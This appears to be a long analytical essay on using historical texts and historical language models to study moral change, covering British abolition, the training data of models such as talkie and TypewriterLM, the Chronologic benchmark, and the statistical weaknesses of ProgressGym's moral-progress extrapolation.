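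Money alone doesn't explain how MPs voted on abolition. About 30% of MPs with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, compared with 7% of titled MPs and a single manufacturer. If only income mattered, the merchants should have opposed abolition much more strongly than the aristocrats, but they were fairly neutral. The aristocrats' speeches used the least language of care and fairness, which helps to explain the discrepancy.

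This strongly supports using the texts of powerful people to study what powerful people did, but it gives weaker support to the idea that public argument influenced them. Figueroa and Fouka found no sign that MPs' positions on slavery depended on their constituents' support for abolition. Antislavery votes did respond to labour unrest in Britain, possibly because a popular cause abroad drew attention away from grievances at home. That fits Anderson's view that disruption achieves more than talk, although the disruption came from British workers and the MPs may have learned nothing about slavery from it.

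### Testing both views on abolition

The Saint-Domingue revolt can't explain why the British campaign began, because the campaign was under way by 1788, before the revolt. But enslaved and formerly enslaved people had influenced its founders earlier. James Somerset escaped from his owner in London, and his case led to a 1772 ruling that no one could forcibly send him out of England. In 1783 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, told the campaigner Granville Sharp about the massacre of captives on the slave ship *Zong*. Sharp's papers record both cases, so an elite archive can preserve such influence. But a count of moral words in that archive would not show who had first raised the issue.

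Denmark and France offer a rough comparison. Denmark decided by royal decree in 1792 to end its slave trade, with no mass movement at home. But slavery itself lasted in the Danish West Indies until 1848, when thousands of enslaved people on St Croix rose up and the governor declared them free. France abolished slavery in 1794 because the rebels in Saint-Domingue had left it little choice, and Napoleon restored it in other colonies in 1802. Elite opinion could therefore end a slave trade without a revolt, but a revolt could also force abolition before elites had firmly turned against slavery.

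Moral arguments also existed long before they had much effect. In *The Honor Code*, reviewed in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah attributes the fairly rapid end of British slavery to a sudden change in what people considered honourable. If he is right, a history of antislavery arguments and a history of revolts would both leave out an important cause.

The causes of the final British decision to end slavery are the hardest to separate. University of South Wales' *Cardinal Newman* says slavery ended when it did because political crises had broken up the pro-slavery Tory coalition and because resistance in the Caribbean had convinced legislators that slavery couldn't continue. The great Jamaican revolt began in the last days of 1831 and Parliament reformed its own elections in June 1832, too close together for yearly word counts to separate their effects.

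News from Jamaica took weeks to cross the Atlantic, and newspapers and parliamentary debates carry exact dates, so a researcher could use these daily records to check whether MPs' speeches changed when the ships arrived or only after the election under the new rules. What MPs began to say would matter as much as when they said it. If they began to say that enslaved people had a right to refuse slavery, they had learned what Anderson thinks resistance teaches. MPs who began to say only that slavery was unsafe had learned that it was expensive to defend. The 1833 law suggests that many had learned no more than this, because it paid £20 million to the owners and made the people they had enslaved go on working for them as "apprentices".

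Researchers could use lecture tours to test more directly whether testimony taught people something that white abolitionists' arguments had not. Formerly enslaved Americans, including Douglass, spoke in towns across Britain and Ireland in the mid-nineteenth century, and local papers reported their visits. A researcher could compare how those papers wrote about American slavery before and after a visit, then make the same comparison for towns that heard only white speakers. Lecturers tended to go where sympathisers invited them, so the two groups of towns would need to have had similar coverage of slavery before the lectures.

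## Whose views does a historical language model express?

A historical language model condenses millions of texts into one set of patterns, and its answers don't come with the date and editor that help a researcher ask who was behind a change in a newspaper's language. Researchers have to start with the training text to learn whose views the answers reflect.

### What three models learned from

Three of the largest historical models are talkie (Levine and colleagues), Ranke-4B (Göttlich and colleagues) and TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues). Larger models have more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and are generally more capable.

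| Model | Parameters | Training text | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | End of 1930 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | Several versions, 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |

Talkie's text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, but Levine and colleagues do not give the share of each. The shares matter because judges, inventors and novelists differ greatly in how much they write about right and wrong. The text stops at the end of 1930 because that was the United States copyright cut-off when Levine and colleagues built the model, not because the date has historical significance.

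Luo and colleagues publish a breakdown of TypewriterLM's training text. Harvard books supply nearly all of it. Parliamentary debates supply 0.36%, about five times as much as the Old Bailey trials. Luo and colleagues discarded every Harvard volume with an OCR score of 92 or less, although the collection averages 88. This probably excluded many older and more cheaply printed books. They describe the resulting corpus as centred on the United States and Britain.

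Göttlich and colleagues named their model after Leopold von Ranke, the nineteenth-century historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was. They also cite Ahmad's warning that such models inherit every imbalance in what archives kept and digitised and in which languages dominate, and so risk reproducing colonial hierarchies.

### Do models take on the views of their books?

Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, tested this with bestselling novels. They fine-tuned three modern models, making a separate version of each for every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. They took titles from the *Publishers Weekly* bestseller lists, kept only novels they could get online, and added some from the *New York Times* lists where a decade had lost too many. This left 593 novels, with the fewest from the 1950s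 (64) and the most from the 1990s (97). White and Christian authors predominated, and men outnumbered women, though less so in recent decades.

Each version then completed sentences such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is", 50 times per sentence. GPT-4 sorted the answers. These are some of the results for Llama 3, one of the three models:

| Answer | 1950s | 1980s | 2000s | 2010s |
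|---|---|---|---|---|
| The CEO is a woman | 8% | 4% | 12% | 22% |
| A woman is engaged to a woman | 2% | 0% | 10% | 12% |
| The mathematician is Black | 28% | 22% | 14% | 6% |
| The person defacing a monument is Muslim | 22% | 36% | 38% | 48% |

The first two rows look as one would expect from the novels. The third is hard to believe, since it would mean Black mathematicians were more prominent in the bestsellers of the 1950s than in those of the 2010s. Madhusudan and colleagues link the fourth to the 11 September 2001 attacks, because the figure rose from 26% in the 1990s to 38% in the 2000s. But that rise, from 13 answers to 19, could easily be chance, and the figure had already reached 36% in the 1980s.

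The CEO result is stranger, because the term didn't appear in the 1950s novels at all. Madhusudan and colleagues count this in their method's favour, since word embeddings trained on the same novels could give no result for CEOs. But the 1950s model may have generalised from other bosses in the novels or drawn on the modern text it was first trained on, and it is impossible to tell which from the answers alone.

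The study's best argument is that the three models ended up alike. After the extra training, they made the nurse a woman in 69 to 73% of answers and the CEO a man in 47 to 53%. However, all three had already learned from modern text that contains the same stereotypes. A useful control would be to shuffle the novels across decades and repeat the training. If the models trained on shuffled novels differed from one another as much as the original three, the decades would have had little to do with the original differences. The study is decent evidence that a few dozen novels can shift a model's answers, but weak evidence about when any particular attitude changed.

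### Simulated people or surviving archives?

In 2024 Michael Varnum, Nicolas Baumard, Mohammad Atari and Kurt Gray proposed that behavioural scientists use historical models as stand-ins for people who have died. They hope to reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the training text (quoted by Underwood and colleagues).

In Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*, Varnum gives two reasons for optimism. First, when researchers used ChatGPT to simulate participants in 70 large survey experiments, the results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. Second, current models resemble people in Western, English-speaking countries more than people elsewhere, presumably because people in those countries wrote so much of the training text. A model trained on another culture's writing should therefore pick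 up that culture's way of thinking.

Varnum admits that the surviving text leans towards an educated elite. He suggests comparing the model's answers with other historical records and weighting them by what psychologists know about social class today. The weighting assumes that class affected opinion in the past much as it does now.

The second reason for optimism is also the main reason for doubt, because if today's models resemble the people who write most of the web, a model of 1850 will resemble the people who wrote most of the surviving books. The correlation of 0.9 is impressive, but researchers could calculate it only because they had real participants to compare with. A correlation can also miss large errors, since it would be unchanged if every simulated effect were twice its true size.

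Poibeau (2026), in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, rejects the idea that these models simulate past minds or populations. On this view they represent the structure of surviving archives, which literacy, genre and preservation have all shaped. Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" with three kinds of claim: textual, discursive (about how people debated a subject) and population-level. For the student who asks about slavery in 1850, the ladder might look like this:

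| Claim | Example | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Textual | Surviving books from 1850 often use "slavery" near "sin" | A model that reproduces the patterns in its texts |
| Discursive | Antislavery writers relied more on religion than on economics | Enough texts from that debate, and a model that keeps its sides apart |
| Population-level | Most Americans thought slavery was a sin | Evidence that connects the texts to people who wrote nothing |

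*This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, in Popular Science, describes a historical model that was given the opening "It was the year of our Lord 1834". The model continued with a scene of protest and petition in the streets of London and mentioned Lord Palmerston, who was foreign secretary at the time. This suggests that the model had learned what London texts from the period were about, but it would be a mistake to treat the next paragraph it generates as a protester's opinion.

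Some answers from historical language models express nobody's view because they are simply mistakes. When Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM what a wheel was, it produced "a circular disk, revolved by a locomotive". Anyone who had seen a cart would have known this was wrong. They also tested several historical models on events from before each model's cut-off. The conversational version of talkie gave the right year and at least one other correct detail for 34.5% of the events, while the better version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2%. A fluent answer about slavery could likewise be an error that matches no one's view, elite or otherwise.

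In *Success Without Measure*, Devereaux (2026) makes a broader objection that applies to word counts and embeddings as well as to chatbots. A method can score texts very well without measuring anything about the minds behind them. Devereaux calls this problem "endogenous validation", meaning that the steps that make the texts scoreable also determine what counts as evidence that the scores are right. For example, a researcher might train a model on half of the surviving sermons from 1850 and find that it predicts the other half almost perfectly. The model would have succeeded at predicting sermons, but the result would be the same whether or not the congregations agreed with them. Devereaux asks for credible conditions under which the link between text and mind could turn out to be wrong.

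Varnum's proposal to compare the answers with other records could provide such conditions, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. *What Do Language Models Know About the Past?* shows how the comparison might work. It tested six language models on the occupations of American workers between 1850 and 2024 and compared their answers with the census. The models did well for 1850–1880 and from 1950 onwards, but badly for 1900–1940.

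The study attributes the failure to gaps in the training text, because copyright restricts access to sources from the years between the public domain and the internet. That explanation fits the 1930s better than the earlier decades, since American books from before 1931 are free to use and the supply of digitised text is close to its peak around 1900. Whatever the cause, the models' failure for one period shows that the test is possible to fail. But the test covers only facts about jobs, and the census did not record people's views on slavery.

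In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen, who tested talkie before its release, suggests that researchers could also use parish registers, court testimony and lists of dead people's belongings to simulate a thousand plausible French peasants, artisans and shopkeepers. The simulated people would then debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. Breen calls the output structured speculation. A parish register can supply a weaver's age, marriage and children, but not what the weaver thought of the king. The model would have to fill that in, mostly from what educated people published.

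### What Chronologic found

Chronologic (Underwood and colleagues, September 2026) tests how well models represent the English-speaking past, with 866 questions that draw on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. It checks whether a model can write what a particular kind of author might have written, which puts it on the lower two rungs of Poibeau's ladder.

The researchers started with a random selection from Harvard's digitised books and removed well-known authors, whose work modern models might have memorised. They then searched for perspectives that a random selection tends to miss, and added books by women, the life story of a man who had been enslaved, and English-language works published in Dublin and in Asian cities such as Bombay and Tokyo.

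Most of the harder questions come with a description of the author. One is about how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, in the view of Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist writing in 1922. Basu stressed that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers, from an 1882 colonial government report, credits Macaulay. A model that always gave a single "period" opinion would do badly on questions like this. But Basu and the officials were all highly educated men, and we can't learn from the question what an Indian villager thought.

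If a model's inner workings are public, researchers can score it by calculating how probable it makes the real answer compared with the wrong ones. Otherwise, they let it write freely, and a judge compares its answer with the real and wrong ones. The judge was Claude, a modern model, which followed criteria that people had written for the hardest questions.

| Model | Scored by | Filling gaps | Writing a passage | Facts and reasoning |
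|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, before tuning | Probability | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Same design, trained on the web | Probability | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| talkie, tuned for conversation | Free writing | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Free writing | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Free writing | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong author descriptions | Free writing | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 |
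| GPT-6 Astra | Free writing | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

The first two rows are better evidence than the novels are that training text shapes a model, because the two models have the same design but were trained on different text. Training on old text more than doubled the score for filling gaps.

The large commercial models are far ahead in free writing, but none scored above 71.7 on a scale the researchers set so that genuine passages average 90. Even the strongest models exaggerate whatever seems old-fashioned. Their dialogue has too many thees and thous, and their female characters can be too pious. This is worse than random error for anyone studying moral change, because if simulated Victorian women are more pious than real ones were, any later decline in piety will look too steep.

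The researchers also gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong author descriptions. Scores fell by about 14 points for writing and by 6 or 7 for the other tasks, so the model does use the social context. It still kept four-fifths of its writing score, perhaps because the wording of a question often reveals the period and the expected tone. The test used GPT-5.4, so it doesn't establish that talkie can distinguish a Quaker's views from a planter's.

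Two human readers comparing the same pair of answers agreed on the better one 67% of the time, and Claude's rankings matched the readers' choices 69% of the time. Many of the pairs were deliberately close. Claude therefore seems about as reliable a judge as a person, though people often disagree on this task.

Underwood and colleagues concede that the test leans towards elite experience, so even a perfect score wouldn't support a claim about the whole population. Their search for neglected authors could only turn up people who had published something or left a record.

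### How a model blends decades

Training can also add distortions that weren't in the texts, such as mixing periods. When Breen asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, the median answer was around 1860, seventy years before the cut-off. Asked about the American president, talkie named Herbert Hoover in one reply and James Buchanan in another. The second reply also gave Abraham Lincoln as Buchanan's successor, which would make the date the winter of 1860–61.

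Breen also asked 70 copies of the model about their age, profession and home, and the answers showed authorship bias unusually clearly. The personas were overwhelmingly male, a surprising number were Londoners, and their professions included physician, journalist and gentleman.

Chronologic finds an error in the other direction. When a question specifies a date, the tuned version of talkie writes prose that reads as about 13 years too modern on average. Underwood and colleagues think this is because publishers issued more books in the later decades, so those decades supply more of the training text. The model's default year is too early, so a researcher can't correct both errors by moving every date in the same direction.

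Blending can hide when a moral change happened. Suppose the share of texts condemning some practice jumped from 20% to 80% in 1865, and a model's answer for any year draws evenly on the 20 years before it and the 20 years after. Its answer for 1860 would be about 43%, since 15 of those 40 years come after the jump. The rise would seem to run from 1845 to 1885, so a sudden shift at the end of a war would look like forty years of gradual persuasion.

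Using several cut-off dates, as in Ranke-4B, only partly solves this problem, because a model with a 1946 cut-off excludes later text but still learns from text written in 1850. A better solution is to train a separate model on each period alone. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026) reports that models trained this way from scratch follow historical divisions more closely than existing models given extra training on old text. However, each model has much less text to learn from.

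### How minority views shrink

A model can also make past opinion look more uniform than it appears in the training text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* cites a comparison with modern surveys in which models under-represented minority opinions in particular. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) reported a similar narrowing in GPT-3.5 in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. Both results come from older models trained on modern text, so they are a reason to check historical models for the same problem but don't prove that it occurs there.

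Part of the narrowing can come from a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. At a temperature of 1, a model picks words with exactly the probabilities it has calculated. Users often choose a lower temperature to get more coherent text. If p is the probability of the answer "right" and 1 − p that of "wrong", a temperature of 0.5 changes the probability of "right" to

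p² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Suppose that a model's probabilities match its texts perfectly, and that support for a reform grows steadily:

| Texts that support the reform | Answers that support it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 90% | 99% |

Early reformers almost disappear, and the middle of the change looks much faster than it was, because a 40-point rise in the texts becomes a 68-point rise in the answers. In the extreme case, reporting only the most common answer, as Yakura and colleagues did, would make the whole change appear to happen when support passed 50%.

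This loss adds to those in the selection chain. Published slave narratives would be a tiny part of TypewriterLM's text, so the model would have few of them to learn from, whatever sampling temperature is chosen later.

Researchers can avoid the temperature problem by reading a model's probabilities directly. Underwood and colleagues suggest calculating how the probability of a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the date, country or genre. Behaviour that was officially disreputable might turn out to have been normal in fiction already. They add that no model they tested is accurate enough yet to provide a firm basis for this.

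### Modern models as teachers

A freshly trained model only continues text. To make it answer questions, its makers tune it on examples of good answers, and this tuning can bring in values from outside the period.

Levine and colleagues tried hard to keep modern influence out of talkie. They took their first examples from old reference works, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and collections of fables. But they then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and steered talkie towards the answers Claude preferred. By the end, the average rating for following instructions had risen from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A last round of tuning used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After the process, a smaller version of talkie answered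 in lists, like a web article.

A slightly more tolerant tone on religion or race would be much harder to notice than a list. The effect may be small, because the judge rated how well talkie followed instructions, not whether its morals were acceptable. Both the tuned and untuned models are public, so a researcher could compare the probabilities they assign to the same moral statements.

The old texts used to tune talkie for conversation, which include *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859), have their own slant. Breen thinks such books explain why talkie sounds more late Victorian than 1920s in conversation. Etiquette manuals also describe how people ought to behave, usually because many of them didn't, so a chatbot tuned on them may present a society as more proper than it was.

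Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every answer in TypewriterLM's tuning examples to come from a passage written before 1914 and to use only words from that passage, plus a short list of common ones such as "the" and "this". Fifteen of the sample dialogues use speeches from Parliament. But a modern model wrote many of the questions, and another ranked the answers for quality. If the ranking favoured passages that suit modern taste, such as an 1850 sermon that readers today would applaud, the vocabulary rule wouldn't have prevented this, because those passages also contain only words from their period.

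Later values can also enter a model through misdated training text. An early version of TypewriterLM described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, half a century after its cut-off. Luo and colleagues traced this to the journal of the US House of Representatives, which library records dated to 1789, the year the series began. They can detect leaked events by asking the model about them. They point out that leaked social values are harder to find, because someone has to draw out the relevant answers and then judge whether anyone in 1913 could have given them.

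Breen proposes treating the choice of tuning text as an experiment. Researchers could tune the same base model on different texts, such as Old Bailey testimony, apothecaries' manuals or railway incident reports from colonial India, and compare the results. This would be inexpensive and would show how much of a model's apparent character comes from a small set of examples. A model tuned on the Old Bailey testimony would probably sound more like London's servants and porters, at least as the court reporters rendered them, but most of what it had learned about slavery or women's rights would still come from published books.

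## What happens when an AI system extrapolates moral progress from these texts?

Some researchers hope to use historical language models to predict where morality is heading, so that AI systems don't stay stuck with today's values. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the first full attempt with ProgressGym, an open-source test bed described in their paper of the same name.

One worry is value lock-in, in which a whole society gets stuck with its current beliefs. Developers usually train chatbots on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The chatbots then give advice, write essays and help teach children, and so influence the people whose judgements will train the next chatbot. A chatbot in wide use in 1800 would have learned that respectable people disagreed about slavery, and it might have kept repeating this to readers who would otherwise have changed their minds.

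Qiu and colleagues' remedy is "progress alignment", training AI systems to follow or anticipate moral progress. They model people's values as a hidden state that changes over time. The AI system can't observe these values directly, but it can ask questions, and its behaviour may affect how the values change. To build and test methods for this, the researchers needed people from many periods to question, so they made substitutes from old texts.

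### Eighteen models and three tasks

The substitutes are versions of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, the researchers further trained a small version (8 billion parameters) and a large one (70 billion) on that century's texts, producing 18 models. They then taught the models to answer questions, using about 3,000 examples that GPT-4 had judged free of moral opinions and of references to any period. The experiments used only the small models.

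The researchers measured a model's values by asking it 5,104 multiple-choice questions and condensing the answers into 19 scores. Ten scores cover rules such as "Do not kill" and "Do your duty", five cover the moral concerns in the Moral Foundations Dictionary, and four cover worldviews, from traditional to "integrated". The questions were meant to make sense in any century, but one asks whether a student who missed a graded assignment should invent a family tragedy, and thirteenth-century universities did not have graded assignments.

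An AI system then moves through the centuries and faces one of three tasks:

- In PG-Follow, it learns from each century's answers and earns points for matching that century's values.
- In PG-Predict, it learns from the same answers but earns more points for matching later centuries.
- In PG-Coevolve, its answers also help to train a simulated human population, and it earns points if that population moves towards later centuries' values.

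### The kind of text changes with the century

The texts come from four sources. The last column multiplies the number of documents by their average length, both of which Qiu and colleagues report:

| Source | Years covered | Documents | Share of all text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books | 1221–2011 | 3,130 | 2.5% |
| Early English Books Online | 1473–1865 | 60,221 | 18.0% |
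| Pile of Law, a collection of US legal documents | 1710–2022 | 1,752,484 | 68.6% |
| Library of Congress scans | 1770–2010 | 13,319 | 10.8% |

Qiu and colleagues also chart how much text each source supplies in each century, and the mix of sources changes over time. All the text from before 1473 comes from Project Gutenberg. Early printed English books then join it, followed by American legal documents in the eighteenth century. After 2011, only the legal documents remain. Copyright keeps most recent books out of free collections, so the twenty-first-century model probably learned almost entirely from American law.

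"Legal documents" is a loose label, since the collection also includes letters to and from the founders of the United States. In an 1804 letter, a New Jersey man offers Thomas Jefferson his thoughts on events in Europe. But a court ruling or a letter to the president is still very different from a medieval saga.

The thirteenth-century texts come from very few authors. In PKU-Alignment's online preview of the data, the first ten are five works by Snorri Sturluson, an Icelandic chieftain and historian, and five by the theologian Thomas Aquinas. All ten are translations made centuries later, two of them into Finnish. Comparing the thirteenth and twenty-first centuries therefore largely means comparing later translations of medieval classics with American legal writing.

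The researchers describe only one historical trend in detail, the decline of religion in the corpus. They had GPT-4 rate sample texts for features such as religion and democracy, then trained a program to extend the ratings to the whole corpus. Ratings for religion peak in the sixteenth century and fall sharply after the seventeenth, which the researchers connect with the Reformation and the Enlightenment. They may be right, but legal documents also enter the corpus in the eighteenth century, and records of property disputes mention God less often than sermons do. This change in the mix of texts could account for much of the fall.

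The ratings are also less reliable after the change in sources. For texts from the fourteenth to the eighteenth century, the program explained about 80% of the variation in GPT-4's religion ratings. For texts from the nineteenth and twenty-first centuries, it was less accurate than giving every text the same score.

### A modern model rewrote the old texts

Before training, the researchers gave the texts in small pieces to Mistral-7B, another modern model, and told it to correct scanning errors, remove editors' notes and translate older English and foreign languages into modern English. They chose it for its low cost and judged the results decent.

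The program that cleaned these texts seems to have changed the meaning of a sample from 1491. The cleaned version begins, "When one of the lucky ones shall die", and says that the dying person needs a friend to pray for them. "Lucky" makes little sense at a deathbed, and the original probably had "of likelihood", meaning someone who is likely to die. This mistake is harmless in a passage about prayer, but the program also had to choose modern equivalents for words such as "honest" and "villain", whose moral meanings have shifted. Its choices would tend to make older morality look more like our own.

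The models also had a modern starting point, because Llama 3 was trained on recent text before any of the historical texts. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* suggests that this kind of further training might eventually be one part of a method for representing past viewpoints. ProgressGym's own examples show why it may not be enough. When the researchers asked the thirteenth-century model about God and the king, its answer included the phrase "In many monarchies", which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than someone living under a medieval king.

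Qiu and colleagues acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They say that their corpus is mostly English and doesn't represent most human cultures, that the changing mix of sources may bias the results, and that their models have only a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. ProgressGym also contains no model of how its texts were sampled, which they note is necessary to get an unbiased estimate from a biased sample.

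One of their findings shows how hard the results are to interpret. The models for different centuries gave similar answers about the moral foundations, and the researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable. But the answers would also be similar if the old texts had barely changed what Llama 3 had already learned.

### What extrapolation does to an error

The simplest method in ProgressGym, called "lifelong" alignment, trains the AI system on the current century's answers and repeats this every century, which amounts to copying those answers. The "extrapolative" methods instead project the trend in past answers forward and train the system on the result.

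As before, the measured preference is the population's true preference plus a bias, so m(n) = p(n) + b(n) in century n. The first-order method draws a straight line through the last two centuries and extends it by one:

forecast = 2m(n) − m(n−1).

The second-order method fits a parabola to the last three centuries and extends it by two:

forecast = 6m(n) − 8m(n−1) + 3m(n−2).

Both formulas follow the paper's Theorem 1, in which a method of order M fits a polynomial of degree M to the last M + 1 centuries. The paper prints a condition alongside the theorem, that the M-th difference between centuries is zero. This condition gives a polynomial of one degree less, so the first-order method would only copy the current century. The researchers probably meant the theorem, because they describe copying as the case M = 0.

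Because the formulas only add and subtract, the bias passes through them separately from the true preferences. It adds 2b(n) − b(n−1) to the straight-line forecast and 6b(n) − 8b(n−1) + 3b(n−2) to the parabola's. These errors come on top of any mistake the method would make with perfect data. Here are some invented examples, in percentage points:

| Bias in the last three centuries | Error in the straight-line forecast | Error in the parabola's forecast |
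|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 10, 10, 0 | −10 | −50 |

Extrapolation leaves a constant bias unchanged and amplifies a growing one. Sudden jumps in bias cause the largest errors, and we would expect such jumps when a new source enters the corpus. Even better data can cause errors, as the last row shows. If better sources remove the bias in the latest century but not in earlier ones, both methods extrapolate the correction as if it were a moral trend and overshoot in the opposite direction.

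Extrapolation also magnifies random errors. If each century's estimate has an independent error of about 5 points, the extrapolated value has an error of about 11 points with the straight line and about 52 with the parabola. A historian who plotted all nine centuries of estimates could see that they were noisy, but the parabola uses only the last three.

### Yes-or-no answers

ProgressGym applies these formulas to answers coded as +1 or −1, not to percentages. For each question, a century's model picks one of two answers, so a bias in the corpus matters only if it changes which one the model picks. Suppose 70% of people opposed a practice, but the surviving texts suggest that 90% did. The model would probably pick the answer that condemns the practice either way, and the forecast would be the same. But if 45% opposed it and the texts suggest 55%, the answer could flip, and the program would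 record a complete reversal of opinion.

These are the forecasts for the possible histories that end in +1:

| Two centuries ago | Last century | Now | Straight line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +11 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −5 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +3 | +17 |

The sign determines which answer is preferred, and the size determines how many copies of the comparison go into the training data, up to five. Qiu and colleagues call this copying a "primitive" solution that they chose for convenience.

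The third row is alarming if +1 stands for condemning slavery. A society that turned against slavery a century ago, and still condemns it, is forecast to approve of it again, because a parabola that rises and then levels off has to come back down. The AI system then trains on five copies of that forecast.

An error in dating the change can therefore reverse the forecast. Suppose opinion really turned in the current century, as in the second row. If later generations were more likely to keep the previous century's antislavery texts, the change could appear a century early in the corpus, as in the third row. The parabola's forecast would then switch from five copies against slavery to five copies in favour. The straight line is safer here because its forecast would only weaken from three copies to one.

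### What the scores can and can't reveal

Qiu and colleagues combined each method with two standard ways of training on human judgements. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the comparisons directly. These are the scores for runs that started afresh from the original model in each century:

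| Task and highest possible score | Training | Copying | Straight line | Parabola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-Follow (8) | DPO | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| PG-Follow (8) | RLHF | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| PG-Predict (45) | DPO | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.8 |
| PG-Predict (45) | RLHF | 16.8 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
| PG-Coevolve (45) | DPO | 36.7 | 36.5 | 39.0 |
| PG-Coevolve (45) | RLHF | 38.6 | Failed | Failed |

With DPO, copying the present did slightly better than extrapolation at prediction, the task extrapolation was designed for. With RLHF, extrapolation did better. Some of the low RLHF scores may reflect technical failures, because repeated training sometimes left a model unable to follow instructions, and those rounds scored zero in the first two tasks. Qiu and colleagues call the results "exploratory and far from conclusive", and they are not evidence that moral history follows a line or a parabola.

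The scores are also hard to judge in absolute terms. Each is a sum of cosine similarities, which measure whether two lists of numbers have similar proportions. Suppose one model scores 0.6 for honesty and 0.4 for duty, and another scores 0.4 and 0.6. They have opposite priorities, yet their cosine similarity is 0.92. Copying with DPO averaged 0.86 per century on PG-Follow, which may therefore be less impressive than it sounds. A score for a model that never updated its values would help, but the results don't include one.

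A more basic problem is that the "true" future values used to score forecasts come from models trained on the same corpus. Suppose support for a reform stayed at 40% for four centuries, but changes in the sources made it appear to rise from 40% to 50%, 60% and then 70%. A straight line through the second and third centuries predicts 70% for the fourth. The model trained on the fourth century's texts also gives 70%, so this forecast would get a perfect score and a correct forecast of 40% would score lower.

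The benchmark therefore can't distinguish a method that has learned how morality changes from one that has learned how the corpus changes. This is an example of what Devereaux calls endogenous validation. A better algorithm wouldn't solve the problem and might make it worse by predicting changes in the corpus more accurately.

PG-Predict also rewards resemblance to later centuries, which assumes that history has moved in the right direction. Qiu and colleagues never list which values should win, but this scoring conflicts with their statement that they make no assumptions about the direction of moral progress. Given the sources, a system could also earn points for shifting from the style of medieval theologians to that of American lawyers.

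PG-Coevolve is supposed to reproduce the loop in which AI systems learn from people they have already influenced. In the published pseudocode, however, the AI system learns each century's preferences from the original historical model rather than from the simulated people it has influenced, so its influence on them doesn't affect its later training.

Evidence from outside the corpus would make a fairer test. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) uses the General Social Survey, which has questioned samples of Americans since 1972. These samples include people who never publish anything, so a forecast that only tracked changes in publishing could fail the test. However, the survey covers only about half a century, or half of one century-long step in ProgressGym.

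### Is imperfect history better than freezing the present?

The best argument for ProgressGym is that doing nothing also has risks. In the funding application *Moral Progress in AI to Prevent Premature Value Lock-in*, Qiu argues that imperfect methods could still do better than lock-in and capture much of the benefit of moral progress. Qiu thinks permanent lock-in could be as bad as extinction, and if so, even a crude remedy deserves research.

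Later work gives the worry some support. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied real conversations with ChatGPT and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of concepts after the release of new versions, which they say partially supports their hypothesis. But new versions can also attract new users, which would change the mix of conversations, and a drop in diversity is much less than permanent lock-in. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built mathematical models of societies that use AI heavily. They highlight the risk of lock-in when alignment methods don't adapt as values change.

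Freezing present values is dangerous, but extrapolation isn't necessarily safer. Suppose that 50% of people support a reform and that moral progress would raise support to 60%. Freezing present values would leave an error of 10 points. A forecast off by 20 points would be worse, and a single 10-point jump in the bias can add that much error to a straight-line forecast. Whether extrapolating from imperfect history is better than freezing present values depends on the size of the errors in that history, which ProgressGym can't measure.

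An AI system could also keep learning from living people. Qiu objects that repeated updates can still cause lock-in, because the people will have been talking to AI systems. The objection is fair, but it also applies to extrapolation. The researchers say that extrapolation avoids the problem by predicting what people's values would have been without AI. This works while the data come from before AI systems were common. Once people have used the system for a while, their latest answers reflect its influence, and both formulas rely heavily on those answers. Living people do have one clear advantage as a source, because researchers can choose a representative sample of them.

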